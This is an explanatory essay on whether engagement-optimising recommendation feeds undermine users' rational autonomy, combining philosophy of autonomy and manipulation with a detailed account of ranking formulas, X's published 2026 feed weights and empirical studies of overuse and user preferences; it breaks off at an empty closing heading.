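# Persuasive, opaque recommendation algorithms and users' rational autonomy

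## What are recommendation algorithms, and what is rational autonomy?

Recommendation algorithms, or recommender systems, are software that selects and orders what people see on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and most other large online platforms. Critics argue that these systems hold people's attention by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, and so take away some of their rational autonomy. Rational autonomy is the ability to govern one's life by reasons one can recognise, assess and endorse. Defenders reply that people need help to find anything among so many items, and that useful suggestions don't reduce anyone's autonomy.

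A woman opens an app at ten in the evening to tell a friend where to meet tomorrow. After replying, she notices a video in the feed, watches it and then others, and is still scrolling at twenty to eleven. Nobody forced her or lied to her, and she could have closed the app at any moment. But she never decided to spend forty minutes this way, and at ten she would have said she didn't want to. Critics say that a company built the software to produce evenings like this one. They also say that it works through her weaknesses in ways she cannot see, that it wrongs her, and that nobody is held accountable for it.

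Overruns of this kind seem to be common. Terzimehić, Bemmann and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Method Exploration into the Mobile Phone Rabbit Hole*, tracked the Android phones of 21 people for two weeks. When participants unlocked their phones, an app asked what they intended to do, and when they locked them, it asked whether they had done more than that. Messaging was the most frequent intention. Participants answered the second question for 1,738 sessions, about an eighth of the total, and reported doing more than they intended in 26% of them. Those sessions lasted 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 4.2 minutes for the rest.

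The same data offer the critics only limited support. Participants regretted only about 15% of the overruns for which they answered a question on regret. Social media apps took up more minutes in the long sessions, but roughly the same share of the time; games were the only category whose share grew. An overrun could also be time spent on something useful, such as a work email. And the researchers recruited people by asking whether they ever spent longer on their phones than planned, which probably drew in those who do. So the study makes the woman's evening look familiar, but it doesn't show that a recommender system caused it or that most people mind.

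### What the systems are for

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender system as one that takes a large set of items and determines which to show a given user. The items may be posts, videos, news stories, songs or products. The system infers what to show largely from the past behaviour of the user and of people who behaved similarly.

Platforms need some way to choose what to show because they have far more material than anyone can look at. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts from accounts they followed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, while a ranked feed puts the posts the system scores highest at the top. TikTok's main page is also ranked, but it depends very little on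 whom the user follows, so the woman in the example may never have heard of the people whose videos she watched.

Recommender systems provide a real service by filtering out irrelevant options. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), though worried about these systems overall, grant in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that such filtering may help people with limited time and attention choose better.

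The software's standard for a good choice depends on how the platform earns its money. Most social platforms charge users nothing and sell advertisers space among the posts, so they can show more advertisements when people stay longer and return more often. But revenue is a poor guide for choosing each recommendation, because nobody can measure how showing one video to one person affects next year's income. Companies therefore use engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and which gives the system feedback on every item it shows. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, engagement serves as a stand-in for companies' larger goals because an engaged user is more likely to return and bring in advertising revenue. The system predicts how a user will react to each item and orders the items mainly by those predictions.

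"Mainly" is needed because platforms also remove or demote some highly engaging material, and Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Nor does every recommender system serve advertisers. Netflix and Amazon use them to recommend films and goods. Still, The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) describes the usual targets as engagement, retention or revenue, and not necessarily the user's well-being. These targets can coincide with well-being, since a bored or disgusted user may leave, but they can also diverge from it.

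Williams (2017), in *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, compares the second situation to a faulty satellite navigation device. People would return a device that kept driving them to the wrong side of town, yet they put up with information technology that takes them somewhere other than where they meant to go. Williams, who spent more than ten years at Google, thinks that competition for attention pushes designers to exploit psychological biases. The comparison fits the woman with the message, because she had a destination. It fits less well when someone opens an app just to see what is there, because the app can't then take them to the wrong place in any obvious sense. In the Munich phone study, "no concrete intention" was the second most common answer people gave when unlocking their phones.

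Feeds are easily confused with search engines and advertising systems. A user's query limits what a search engine can sensibly return, whereas a platform has almost complete control over what its feed suggests. Advertisements appear among the posts in a feed, but a different recommender system selects them, as Thorburn and colleagues note. That system weighs how likely the user is to buy against what the sale would bring in. An experiment showing that targeted advertisements sell more shoes is therefore little evidence of how a ranked feed affects its readers. The European Union's law on online platforms, the *Digital Services Act* (2022), defines recommender systems more broadly. Article 3(s), as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers any automated system by which a platform suggests or prioritises information, including the results of a user's search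 on the platform.

### Three ideas of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) begins by stating that autonomous agents are self-governing. Personal autonomy is broader than the "moral autonomy" of the Kantian tradition, which is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. The encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that people can have or lack personal autonomy in any part of their lives, which would include how they spend their free time.

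Upbringing, friends and the weather affect what everyone does, but it would be silly to call each of them a threat to autonomy. Philosophers have not agreed on which influences undermine people's ability to govern themselves and which only give them material for their own decisions. Three of their ideas are especially useful for thinking about recommendation feeds.

Harry Frankfurt's idea is that people act autonomously when they act on desires they endorse. He observed in 1971 that people have second-order desires, meaning desires about their own desires. Course notes from Pomona College describe the best-known illustration. An unwilling addict wants the drug, wants that craving not to move him, and takes the drug anyway; he can say that the force moving him is not his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug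 of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped. If the woman keeps scrolling while wishing she did not want to, she is in a much milder version of the unwilling addict's position. Her neighbour, who likes to end the day with an hour of videos and is glad to like it, is not, even if the same software ranks both feeds. On this view, one has to know what someone thinks of her own desire to tell whether she has lost autonomy, and neither the software's code nor the time she spends scrolling can show that.

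Philosophers such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take a different approach, asking whether a person's motives respond to a wide enough range of normative reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person notices it. For example, the woman has to be up at six, or her friend is still waiting for an answer. One way to test whether she responds to such reasons is to imagine the facts changed. She would surely drop the phone if she smelled smoke, but she might not drop it on remembering the early alarm. If only an emergency could move her, her scrolling responds to very few of the reasons she has. This test can find a fault where Frankfurt's finds none, because someone can be perfectly content to scroll while responding to none of the reasons to stop.

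In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz judges autonomy over a whole life more than by single choices. *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) quotes his description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life", which makes it important how that life came to be what it is. Suppose two men have each spent their evenings for five years watching videos about restoring motorcycles. One chose the hobby and searched for videos, while the other watched whatever came next, which happened to be about motorcycles. Their evenings look the same from outside, but the first man did more to shape his. Being "part" author is a standard people can meet, since a chance conversation could have started the same hobby, and the second man may still make it his own.

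Raz adds that autonomy requires independence from coercion and manipulation, as well as adequate mental abilities and an adequate range of options. Burra concludes from this that a manipulator can invade someone's autonomy without taking any option away. If so, the fact that users can always close the app does not settle whether a feed undermines their autonomy.

### Five kinds of influence

Rational persuasion gives someone reasons and leaves her to judge them, as when a friend argues that she will feel better tomorrow if she sleeps now. Coercion uses a threat to make the alternatives unacceptable; Raz's example is a threat to break a pianist's fingers unless he complies. Deception gives someone a false belief, as an app would if it showed a badge for a nonexistent message. Nudging, a term that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced, steers people towards better choices by subtly arranging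 their options, without coercion, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. Manipulation steers someone by means other than open reasons or force, for instance by making her feel guilty for wanting to leave. Its exact definition is disputed.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing manipulation from other forms of power is important and difficult. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that manipulation pervades our lives and that we still do not understand it well. The categories also overlap. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if told that 90% survive it than if told that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording, expecting that effect, says nothing false and threatens nobody. This could be a nudge, manipulation, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*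 (2018), which discusses the case, reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

Ranked feeds are also hard to classify. Individual posts may contain arguments, lies or threats, but putting one post above another is none of these. It looks most like arranging food in a cafeteria. However, Thaler and Sunstein had in mind arrangements that help people choose better, whereas a platform arranges its feed at least partly to make money. Bonicalzi and colleagues raise the possibility that recommendations are just an online equivalent of word of mouth.

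A platform can also say, correctly, that some post has to come first, but it doesn't follow that every deliberate order is fair. Defenders of nudging similarly argue that a cafeteria has to display its food in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

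### What the charge claims

The charge against recommender systems runs together five claims, and a reasonable person could accept some and reject others.

1. The systems exploit weaknesses in users' reasoning. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, have in mind both emotional states, such as anger and addiction, and the plain limits of human deliberation. They liken many digital platforms to casinos that condition their customers, with clicks and viewing time in place of lever pulls. To make this good, critics have to show more than that feeds hold attention. A good novel does that too.

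2. The effect is large. The test is what the same person would have done with another feed, or with none; the woman might have spent the forty minutes watching television. Advertising is a warning here. Critics have long accused it of creating desires, and Michael Phillips, who reviewed a large body of evidence in 1997, concluded that they vastly overestimated its power.

3. The influence is hidden. This can mean that the user does not notice how the feed affects her, or that outsiders cannot find out why a system shows what it shows, which is what opacity means. Someone may know perfectly well that an app recommends videos and have no idea why she got this one. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay insists that the basic workings are simple to understand, and puts the remaining obscurity down to details that companies keep to themselves.

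4. It is wrong. Size does not decide this. A teacher may change a pupil's whole life and do nothing wrong, while Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that a system built to trick people can fail to respect them even when experienced users see through the trick.

5. Nobody answers for it. Managers choose the target, engineers train the model, strangers make the videos, and the woman herself keeps moving her thumb. Each of them can point to the others, and it may be that no one at the company ever intended that she, in particular, should still be awake.

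## How does an engagement-optimising feed decide what to show?

When a user's app asks for more videos, software, rather than an employee, narrows an enormous stock of items to a short list. Thorburn and colleagues found that the large platforms do this in much the same stages. Moderation removes some items. A rough search then retrieves candidates, a model predicts how the user would react to each, a formula turns the predictions into a ranking score, and a final pass adjusts the order. The platform adds advertisements, shows the user the result and records what they do. Engineers later use those records to retrain the model.

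### Finding the candidates

Moderation here means the automated part of a longer process that also involves written policies, human reviewers and appeals. Filters look for material such as nudity, coordinated fake accounts or false health claims. They remove some items from the pool and flag others so that a later stage can rank them lower. A platform typically applies these filters once for all users, whereas every later stage depends on the individual user.

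By the 2010s the largest platforms had catalogues of hundreds of millions of items. No single ranking model can evaluate that many for every request, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI*. Platforms therefore start with a search that needs little computation to select candidates, then apply a more computationally demanding model only to those. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual number of candidates at about 500. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025 and found about 1,700 candidates.

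Some candidates are easy to find because they are recent posts from accounts the user follows, but suitable posts by strangers are harder to find. The notes that X (2026) published with its newer code describe a common method, the "two-tower" model. One part of a neural network turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, and another part turns every post into a list of the same length. To compare a user with a post, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and a higher total means a better match.

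Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the list for a man who watches motorcycle videos was (0.9, 0.1). A clip about carburettors at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a clip about sourdough at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Real lists are much longer (the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers), and the numbers don't stand for topics that anyone chose. The search is fast because the system can work out the posts' lists in advance. It is also crude, and a post it leaves out won't appear, however highly the ranking model would have scored it.

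### Predicting reactions and adding them up

For each candidate, the ranking model estimates the probability of actions such as liking, commenting on or sharing it, and often how long the user will look at it (dwell time). A predicted probability of 0.05 for a like means that about five in a hundred such showings should end in a like. To identify which other users' reactions are a good guide, the model relies mostly on past behaviour, but Brown (2026) notes in *Recommended Selves* that it also uses age, location and social connections.

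A formula then combines the predictions into one number. Thorburn and colleagues give this simplified version, with weights they made up for illustration:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected dwell time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability. The first four terms predict what the user will do. The last three are estimates about the post itself, which come from moderation and are the same for every user.

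Take two posts by people the woman follows. Post A is a pleasant holiday photograph, and post B is a provocative remark about people who take holidays. Neither looks like clickbait or comes from a fake account, so the last three terms are zero for now.

| | Weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
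| Comment | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| **Score** | | | **1.43** | | **1.85** |

B ranks above A with half the likes because people who feel provoked tend to comment and share, and the formula gives comments and shares more weight than likes. The formula has no term for provocation itself. Dwell time makes up most of both scores but doesn't affect the order, because the model predicts that she will look at both posts for equally long. With the other weights unchanged, a like would have to count for more than 9.4 points instead of 1 for A to rank first.

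Now suppose a classifier gives B an 8% chance of being clickbait. That lowers B's score by 0.8 points to 1.05, so the feed shows A first. Any probability above 4.2% would have had the same effect. Even a low probability of clickbait can therefore outweigh a clear lead in engagement, if the company has given the penalty enough weight.

The feed combines the model's prediction of how likely the woman is to comment, which can be right or wrong, with a decision about how much a comment should count. Employees usually make that decision using experiments on users, surveys and their own judgement. Thorburn and colleagues add that some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, have let software choose the weights that best serve a larger goal such as retention (keeping users coming back). Facebook has varied the weights from user to user. Companies also revise them when the interface changes, since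 a bigger like button, for example, attracts more likes and makes each one less informative.

*Ranking by engagement* (2023) likewise describes the core of most social platforms' ranking as a weighted average of predicted engagement rates, and its author believes the same is true of YouTube, Netflix and Amazon. The other inputs it lists are qualities of the content itself, such as how offensive it might be, and users' answers to survey questions, such as whether they want to see more of this type of content.

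### Variety, advertisements and the log

The formula scores each item separately, which can produce a dull or lopsided feed. If one political story makes many people angry, ten posts about it may take the top ten places. A re-ranking step considers the whole list and spreads similar items out. According to Thorburn and colleagues, Instagram's Explore page has penalised successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many videos in a run may closely resemble one another. More variety isn't always better, because someone who is following breaking news or has asked for an evening of jazz wants similar items.

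The platform then inserts advertisements among the posts. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 version of X's code sets fixed positions for about twenty modules, including advertisements and account suggestions.

As the woman uses the feed, the platform logs her activity, which can include the items she saw, whether she liked or shared them, and whether she moved on after two seconds. Engineers train the prediction models on these records. At this stage they aim for accuracy, whether the model is predicting that she will watch a video to the end or that she will skip it. The scoring formula is what turns accurate predictions into a feed full of things she will probably react to.

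A user's behaviour can also change her feed well before anyone retrains the model. The model's input includes her recent actions, so if she watches three motorcycle videos to the end this evening, that may affect the next batch. The log of users' reactions covers only items the platform chose to show them. A new author's first post has no reactions for the model to learn from, so some platforms deliberately show such posts to a few people to get some.

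### X's feed in 2026

X's "For You" feed is the best-documented example. X released the feed's code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish it and to do so again every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. X updated the release in May and expanded it in August. The code sets out the feed's design, though how much outsiders can learn from it is disputed.

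The system gathers posts through two components. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows, while Phoenix uses the two-tower search to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by people the user has blocked, and posts containing words the user has muted.

Phoenix also ranks the candidate posts, using a transformer, the neural network design behind language models. X adapted this transformer from Grok-1, a language model released by its sister company xAI. It predicts a user's reaction to a post from the user's earlier likes, replies, shares and other actions, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. The May notes list 15 predicted reactions, including positive ones, such as a like or a repost, and negative ones, such as muting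 the author or reporting the post. The engineers also blocked the connections through which one candidate could affect another's score, so the system can store a post's score and reuse it.

X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer choose which facts about a post or a user count as signs of relevance. That claim concerns the model's inputs. People still set the weights that the formula applies to the model's outputs, and the August release included them. The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026) lists them all in *X published the real rules of reach*. These are the most relevant here.

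| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

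According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, the weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. Some users were therefore wrong to divide the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. A one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a chance of about one in 4,700 of a report subtracts the same amount.

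Posts A and B would rank in the same order on X, but with a wider gap. If comments count as replies and shares as reposts, and we leave out viewing time because it is equal, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.555. But if there is a one-in-500 chance that the viewer will report B, it loses 0.468 points and drops behind A. X's formula strongly favours posts that start conversations, but penalises posts that might draw complaints even more strongly.

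The code then adjusts the sum in several ways. When the expected bad reactions outweigh the good ones, it compresses the score into a narrow range just above zero, below every other post. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, which gives newcomers a chance and X some reactions to learn from. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones never keep less than 25%. Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. Finally, the code lowers the scores of posts that are too similar to others in the list.

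The system picks 50 posts but shows only 35. It picks extra because late safety checks will probably remove a few. Advertising can then change the order, so a post's position can depend on more than the reader's predicted reactions. The default code separates posts that advertisers would accept next to their advertisements from those they wouldn't, and it may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears beside acceptable ones.

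The weights have changed considerably. After the company first released its code in 2023, the analyst Sol Messing reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. By August 2026, the ratio had fallen to ten. Bekavac and Mayer also found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, which had nothing to do with predicting what a reader would enjoy. Those multipliers no longer ran in the 2025 code, though the ranking model still took the checkmark into account.

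X has kept adjusting its ranking formula since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who analysed an early December release with the AI model Claude, puts a like at 0.708 points and "not interested" at −55.72. Mick presents this as a tougher penalty. It is larger in points than in August but slightly smaller relative to a like, down from about 86 likes to 79. Mick also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies. X says that predicted replies to such posts no longer count towards their ranking, although Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this was on. If it is, X has found that its formula encouraged people to fish for replies and has corrected it.

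### TikTok, YouTube and Meta

Public accounts of the other large feeds are less detailed and often older, but they describe systems that work in the same basic way and optimise for somewhat different outcomes.

YouTube at first relied heavily on whether people clicked on a video. Around 2011 and 2012 it switched to how long they watched. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations. One is that counting clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas viewers who finish a video have presumably found something in it. The other is that longer sessions leave room for more advertisements. Both can be true, so the change is weak evidence of the company's motives. In 2016 YouTube's engineers described a neural network trained on what people watched, with one stage for retrieving videos and another for ranking them.

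TikTok also scores videos with an equation and shows users the highest-scoring ones. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, drawing on reporting by the Times, reports that the aim is to keep people on the app longer and bring them back. Those two goals can conflict, since someone who sees only one type of video may get bored and leave. To keep users engaged over the longer term, TikTok's engineers proposed adding variety by showing more from creators the user seemed to like and setting a daily limit on videos with the same tags.

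Meta describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts they find valuable, both from accounts they are connected to and from others. Writing for Lawfare, a group that includes Instagram policy staff disputes the idea that only engagement matters, arguing that ranking also draws on how recent a post is, how relevant it is and what users say in surveys. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but independent descriptions of these systems also include such signals. It is harder to establish how much the signals count. The group's claim would be true even if survey responses had so little weight that they barely changed the feed.

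Meta is also moving towards large language models (LLMs). On the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. Such a ranking model could draw on what a post says as well as on who reacted to it, which should help most with new posts, since they have no reactions yet. The change needn't alter what the feed is optimised for, and X's feed already combines a transformer with an ordinary weighted sum.

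### How the interface removes stopping points

A newspaper's last page and a television programme's closing credits are stopping points, where carrying on takes a new decision or at least a little effort. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove many of these points, and notifications bring people back after they have stopped. These features are not part of the ranking system, but each makes good ranking more effective at holding people's attention.

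With infinite scroll, the app fetches another batch of posts before the user reaches the end of the current one. X's ranker returns 35 posts at a time, but users don't notice where a batch ends because the next one has already loaded. The feed also filters out posts the user has seen. Without this filter, later batches would start repeating earlier ones, which would be a fairly good cue to stop scrolling.

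When a video ends, autoplay starts another unless the user stops it, so she no longer has to choose a video to continue watching. Ranking determines which video comes next. Thorburn and colleagues include YouTube's "watch next" suggestions among the lists that platforms order by this kind of score. Autoplay also adds to the logged viewing time, which can make a user who has fallen asleep appear very interested in the videos.

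Notifications reach users after they have put the phone away. Many are useful, and most people would want to know that a friend has written. But an app can also send notifications about posts it expects to draw someone back, and Twitter has ranked its notifications with the same sort of formula it uses for its feed. Even a purely useful notification leads into an app that also contains the feed. The woman opened her app to tell a friend where to meet, and it still had videos to show her when she had finished.

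Ranking and these features keep her watching longer together than either would alone. If the feed stopped after 35 excellent posts, she would leave after a few minutes, and if it offered an endless supply of boring ones, she would lose interest. With both, whenever one item ends, another that she is likely to watch has already loaded. If her clips averaged thirty seconds, her forty minutes contained about eighty endings. She could have ended the session at any of them, but the app gave her no particular reason to stop at one rather than the next.

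This reasoning explains how the features could lengthen a session, but not by how much. An experiment that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one would measure the effect of the ranking, but not the effect of endless scrolling if both feeds have it.

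## Do clicks show what a person wants?

Ranked feeds depend on inferring what people want from what they do. If a user watches a clip to the end, the system treats that as a sign that she wanted it and shows her more clips like it. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it assumes that people's choices reveal what they prefer. It works well enough for a baker deciding how many rye loaves to make tomorrow. Platforms rely on it because they log what users do with every item, but users seldom tell them what they thought of it.

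The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices alone can't show what someone prefers. Brown gives the example of a smoker. An onlooker who sees him light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Someone would have to talk to him to find out.

Brown then imagines a user who scrolls past one video, say a cookery lesson, and stops for twelve seconds at the next, say a car crash. The log records the same twelve seconds whatever his reason for stopping. He may enjoy crash videos and want more of them, or he may not care which kind he gets. He may think crash videos are a waste of time and want cookery, or think both are a waste and want something else. He may have hated every second, or he may not have been looking at the screen because his wife was talking to him.

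Brown argues that feeds frustrate users' second-order desires by design. Clicks and viewing time are often reflexive, so they correlate poorly with what users, on reflection, want to want. A system that follows these signals will keep offering people things they would rather not be drawn to.

More data would fix some of these errors. The man's wife won't interrupt him only during car crashes, so that error should average out over a few hundred videos. A user who doesn't care what he gets loses nothing. But if he reliably stops for crashes and wishes he didn't, every further video makes the system more likely to show him another. Brown's argument is strongest for habits like this, which people have but wish they didn't. "By design" should be read to mean that the design ignores second-order desires, though it may still serve a user who is glad of his tastes very well. We can't tell from an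 example how many users wish their tastes were different.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Their model likewise assumes a platform run only to make its users happy, so advertising can't explain what goes wrong.

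In one model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

In the simplest case, a user wants, on reflection, to leave after one item, but after each item she continues on impulse with probability p. She is certain to see the first item, sees a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, which makes an average of 1/(1 − p) items. If p is 0.5, the average is 2, and if p is 0.9, it is 10. If each item is worth one unit less to her than whatever she would otherwise be doing, that increase in p raises her average loss from 2 units to 10, while the platform records five times the engagement. For an average of eighty clips, as in the woman's evening, p would have to be 0.9875.

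Someone who could foresee such a loss would never open the app, so the full model gives the reflective self a reason to visit. After each item she remains interested with probability q. While she is interested, each item brings her a value v and costs her W, the value of her time elsewhere. Once her interest ends, further items bring her nothing and still cost W, but she can't leave until impulse lets her. On average:

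Items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, she stays away. Here are some results when v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Tempts her more | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Tempts her more still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
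| Tempts her too much | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 (11 if she came) | 0 (−5 if she came) |

Two of these feeds each produce sessions of five items, but one is worth ten times as much to her as the other. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, engagement rises from 2 to 5 to 6 items and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They also prove that when a platform can change only how tempting its items are, the setting that maximizes engagement gives the user no net benefit.

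They accept that engagement is sometimes a good guide. Tempting items may also be more enjoyable on reflection, in which case engagement and value rise together up to a point and then diverge. Some content is more like salad than chips, and a platform can safely keep serving more of it.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are what the person really wants, which is disputed. The assumption seems right for the unwilling addict. It is less obvious for a man who feels guilty about every hour he doesn't spend working, since his impulsive self may be the better judge of how to spend an evening. The model also holds users' tastes fixed, so it leaves out systems that change them.

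### What people do when they can limit themselves

If people use social media more than they want to, they should be willing to restrict their own future use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. All participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

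A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override it on the spot. They weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a 16% reduction. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Their willingness to pay is hard to explain if time spent reveals what people want, because people have no reason to pay to remove an option they are happy to have.

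Allcott and colleagues also offered some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than participants without the offer in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The researchers take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow.

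The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. In the experiment itself, the limits cut use by 22 minutes, and the researchers used an economic model to estimate how much further it would fall as the habit weakened. The result depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade, although most of the alternatives they tried gave larger figures. The participants had chosen to join, and the pandemic had just begun. The surveys also led them step by step through setting limits that matched their own ideals, so simply adding the feature to a phone would probably reduce use by less.

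The study also provides little evidence about ranking in particular. Web browsers were among the six apps, and a person can spend an unwanted hour in a Snapchat group chat even if no recommender system is involved. The study shows that time spent can overstate what people want by a wide margin, but not how much of the excess a chronological feed would remove.

The effect of self-control problems also varies greatly from person to person. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that returns to the same experiment, estimates that these problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones. People can also use social media too much and still be much better off for having it. The brief puts the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across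 American social media users, but cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

The participants predicted their own use fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%. At least for time, this is close to the foresight Kleinberg and colleagues assume, and it may be why so many people wanted the limits.

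People's choices can also differ from their preferences for reasons other than weak self-control. The brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) on people who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it because everyone else does. A student in that position may open Instagram every day, entirely deliberately, and still wish it didn't exist, so a time limit wouldn't help her. Her behaviour shows what she prefers given that her friends are there, but not whether she wants to live in a world with Instagram.

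### What Twitter users said about their tweets

A more direct test of ranking is to ask people about the items it picks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, hiding them as it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

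Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet), a difference few people would notice. But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75) and left readers angrier (0.37). Across the whole timeline, ranked tweets showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them.

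Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So on politics, at least, the ranking held people's attention with tweets they said they didn't want. On everything else, users rated it no worse than the chronological feed, and perhaps a little better. This supports Brown's argument for political content but counts against a general version of it. Participants also answered a slightly different question from Brown's, since someone may want more celebrity gossip, say so, and still wish he liked it less.

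Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from each person's answers. They scored a tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing readers more from their own side.

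This only roughly shows what ranking by stated preference would do, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half of them were picked for engagement. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological feed doesn't reflect only their own choices, because people tend to follow accounts the ranking has already shown them.

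### Are answers better evidence than clicks?

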